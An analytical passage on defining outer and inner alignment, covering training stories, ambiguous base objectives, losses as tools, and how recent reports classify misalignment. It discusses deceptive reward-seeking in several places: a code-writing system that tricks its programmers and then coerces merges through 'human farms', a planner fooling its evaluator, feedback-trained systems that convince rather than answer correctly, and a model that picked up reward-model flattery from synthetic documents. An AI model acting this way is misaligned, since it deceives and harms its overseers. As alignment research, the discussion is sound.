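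In the pull-request case, whether to blame the feedback or the generalisation depends on what "good feedback" means. If it means rewarding good outputs, the programmers' feedback was good and the system generalised badly. If it means rewarding good outputs produced for good reasons, the answer depends on why the system wrote useful code in training. If it did so to trick the programmers, their feedback was bad, even though they judged every pull request correctly. Similarly, in the next framing, Ngo notes that if developers learn to base rewards on a model's internal activity, they could prevent more failures by changing the rewards, and would therefore blame more failures on the rewards.

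Shah advises developers to stop classifying failures and use the distinction to plan their work. They should decide what good feedback means, build a process that provides it, and search for new situations where the model would act badly. They can add those situations to training or change the model's inductive biases. This plan still requires judgements about new situations, but developers make them as they need them.

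### Training stories

Hubinger's definition of outer alignment assumes a model that gives the best possible answer to every input it ever receives. In a forum discussion of the definition, a commenter asked whether he meant every input that the model *could* receive. Hubinger said no, because that would be harder to define and would rely on a counterfactual. He then conceded that in reinforcement learning, the original reward function "might not really be well-defined over the whole world", and that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept in such cases.

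Another commenter objected that a model could meet Hubinger's condition by memorising the best answer to each of the finitely many inputs it will ever receive. Such a model would have a perfect loss, but it wouldn't seem to be trying to do what its designers want. Adding inputs that the model could have received would rule out memorisation but bring back the counterfactual that Hubinger wanted to avoid.

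Hubinger later proposed the "training story", which one respondent recommended for GPT-3. Its *training goal* describes how the intended model would work inside, and its *training rationale* explains why training should produce that model. The goal doesn't have to be a model that minimises its training loss. This suits language models because, according to the same respondent, most optimism about them rests on the hope that they will generalise in some better way than by minimising that loss. If so, it is true but unhelpful to warn that a model might not learn to minimise cross-entropy.

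Kokotajlo objected that training stories make it easier for people to fool themselves. With the older terms, anyone building a powerful AI system has to write down an objective, and a philosopher can easily find differences between that objective and what people value. With a training story, Kokotajlo expected many developers to give more sophisticated versions of "It just does what I meant it to do", though he didn't fully trust this intuition. A commenter replied that people already deceive themselves this way, and that calling the accounts "stories" makes the danger more obvious.

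The drawback raised in the objection is real, because "what I meant" may be as undefined in a new situation as the reward was. A useful training story therefore has to describe the intended model in enough detail that someone could tell if training produced a different one. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, Hubinger mentions an experiment that suggests how a description can influence behaviour that training never rewarded. Researchers used synthetic documents to teach a language model about an imaginary kind of AI that flatters reward models, and about the traits such an AI would have. They then trained the model to show some of those traits, and it also acquired the others, following the pattern in the documents where the training signal gave no direct guidance.

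The same essay describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of preventing models from generalising in misaligned ways. Neither description refers to a base objective. Hubinger says outer alignment is hard because overseers cannot obtain the ground truth about what such a system is doing, so they lack correct values even for behaviour they can observe.

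### Departing from every reasonable reading

Kokotajlo also tried to save the older definition. He proposed admitting that the base objective is ambiguous, listing several reasonable readings of it, and arguing that a model could plausibly be misaligned with all of them. He thought the ambiguity even strengthened the case for concern, because someone who expects a model to pursue whatever it was trained on has to say whether that means predictive accuracy in general, accuracy on a particular dataset, or reward. The model might have learned one of the objectives they didn't choose.

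The proposal can mean two things, which differ even in the maze with the red doors. Suppose the only reasonable readings are "a red door" and "a door or anything red", and the agent's own objective is "a door".

| | Blue door | Red object that is not a door |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: "a red door" | 0 | 0 |
| Reading: "a door or anything red" | 1 | 1 |
| Agent's objective: "a door" | 1 | 0 |

The agent departs from the first reading at the blue door and from the second at the red object, but never from both in the same situation. If misalignment requires only that an agent depart from each reading somewhere, this agent is misaligned, although every choice it makes is right on some reasonable reading. Requiring a single situation where the agent departs from every reading seems fairer, but then adding readings makes misalignment harder to establish. Here the two readings differ on both new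 situations, so under this requirement no agent that assigns only 0 or 1 could be misaligned.

The best objection is that the pull-request system in the human-farms example isn't misaligned with every reading of the reward. It departs from "useful code" but not from "code that a programmer merges". A defender can reply that no reasonable reading would count coerced merges, but then the verdict depends on what counts as reasonable. Or the defender can reply that the designers specified the reward badly, which is just as dangerous as pseudo-alignment. The second reply is fair, but it means a model can pass the test and still be disastrous.

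Developers could instead average over the readings. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that a designer has preferences about every possible course of events but has not had time to write them down. The designer assigns a probability to each reward function that might express those preferences, and an agent's performance is its expected total reward across all of them.

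Marklund and colleagues compare this performance with two reference values. The *baseline value* is what the designer gets if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is what the designer gets from a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a random sequence of states. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the baseline, while an agent that undoes most of the benefits of past human activity falls much closer to the orthogonal value.

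Suppose the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. The farms score 5 if the designer cares about useful code and free programmers, and 150 if the designer cares only about merges. If the second reading has a probability of 2%, the average is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 150 = 7.9. This is close to the orthogonal value, even though the farms score well above the baseline on the second reading. The method requires a probability for each reading and a common scale for their scores. It also assumes that the designer could in principle specify preferences for every state, so it stipulates a total function instead of finding one in the training signal.

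### A loss as a tool

Alex Turner argues that a loss doesn't have to express a goal. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard*, he compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws. That isn't the trainer's goal, but it helps the dog learn to stand. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what value the treats would have had in a situation where nobody gave any. Turner thinks it probably doesn't matter what score the loss function would give to a factory plan that a very capable AI system makes after release.

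Turner also doubts that robust alignment with a loss would be desirable. A system trained to make diamonds might learn to care about the score that an evaluator gives its plans. It would then look for plans that fool the evaluator, whereas a system that cared about diamonds would have no reason to. He cites people as evidence that good values can develop in another way. A soldier who jumps on a grenade to save friends is not maximising the activity of the brain's reward system, although past rewards helped to form the soldier's loyalty.

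In an imagined dialogue, Turner considers the objection that developers can train a chess program by rewarding wins, without working out how each reward changes the network. Turner agrees, because chess has a precise winning condition that a program can check. Shah compares treating training as a search for high reward to Newtonian mechanics, and following the effect of each update to quantum mechanics. The second approach is more accurate but harder to reason about.

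Another objection is that developers control reward functions much better than they control what a network learns. Turner accepts this and doubts that anyone will have a precise theory of how training shapes values in time to use it. He says he would become more pessimistic about the approach if it did not lead to new, experimentally confirmed findings within about a year.

A more basic difficulty is that Turner's view removes the need to extend the loss but still requires a standard for judging what training produces. Turner can explain the CoinRun agent's behavior without assigning a reward to the moved coin, because running right led to every reward in training and the rewards strengthened that habit. But to call the result a failure, he has to appeal to what the designers wanted. This is obvious for the moved coin. For the next-word predictor, someone has to decide what the developers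 wanted on the new question, just as someone had to decide on the next word.

### Definitions based on intentions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. By this definition, the human farms are a clear case of misalignment whether the training objective was useful code or merged code, since nobody intended to imprison programmers.

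The same ambiguity arises when the report distinguishes two causes of misalignment. A model may be given an imperfect proxy for the intended goal, or it may draw the wrong general lesson from its training data. The farms could be an example of either, again depending on whether the objective was merged code or useful code. The report's own example of a poor proxy is easier to classify, because the fault appeared in the rewards that people actually gave. Training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

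Two reports from 2025 differ over how to classify a goal that training doesn't fully specify. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, attributes goal misgeneralisation to an underspecified training signal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats underspecification as a common cause of goal misspecification, and attributes misgeneralisation to limited training data. It adds that both problems can occur in the same system.

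CoinRun seems to fit both accounts. Its reward signal underspecified the goal. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls the goal correctly specified, because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin, and that condition describes the reward function.
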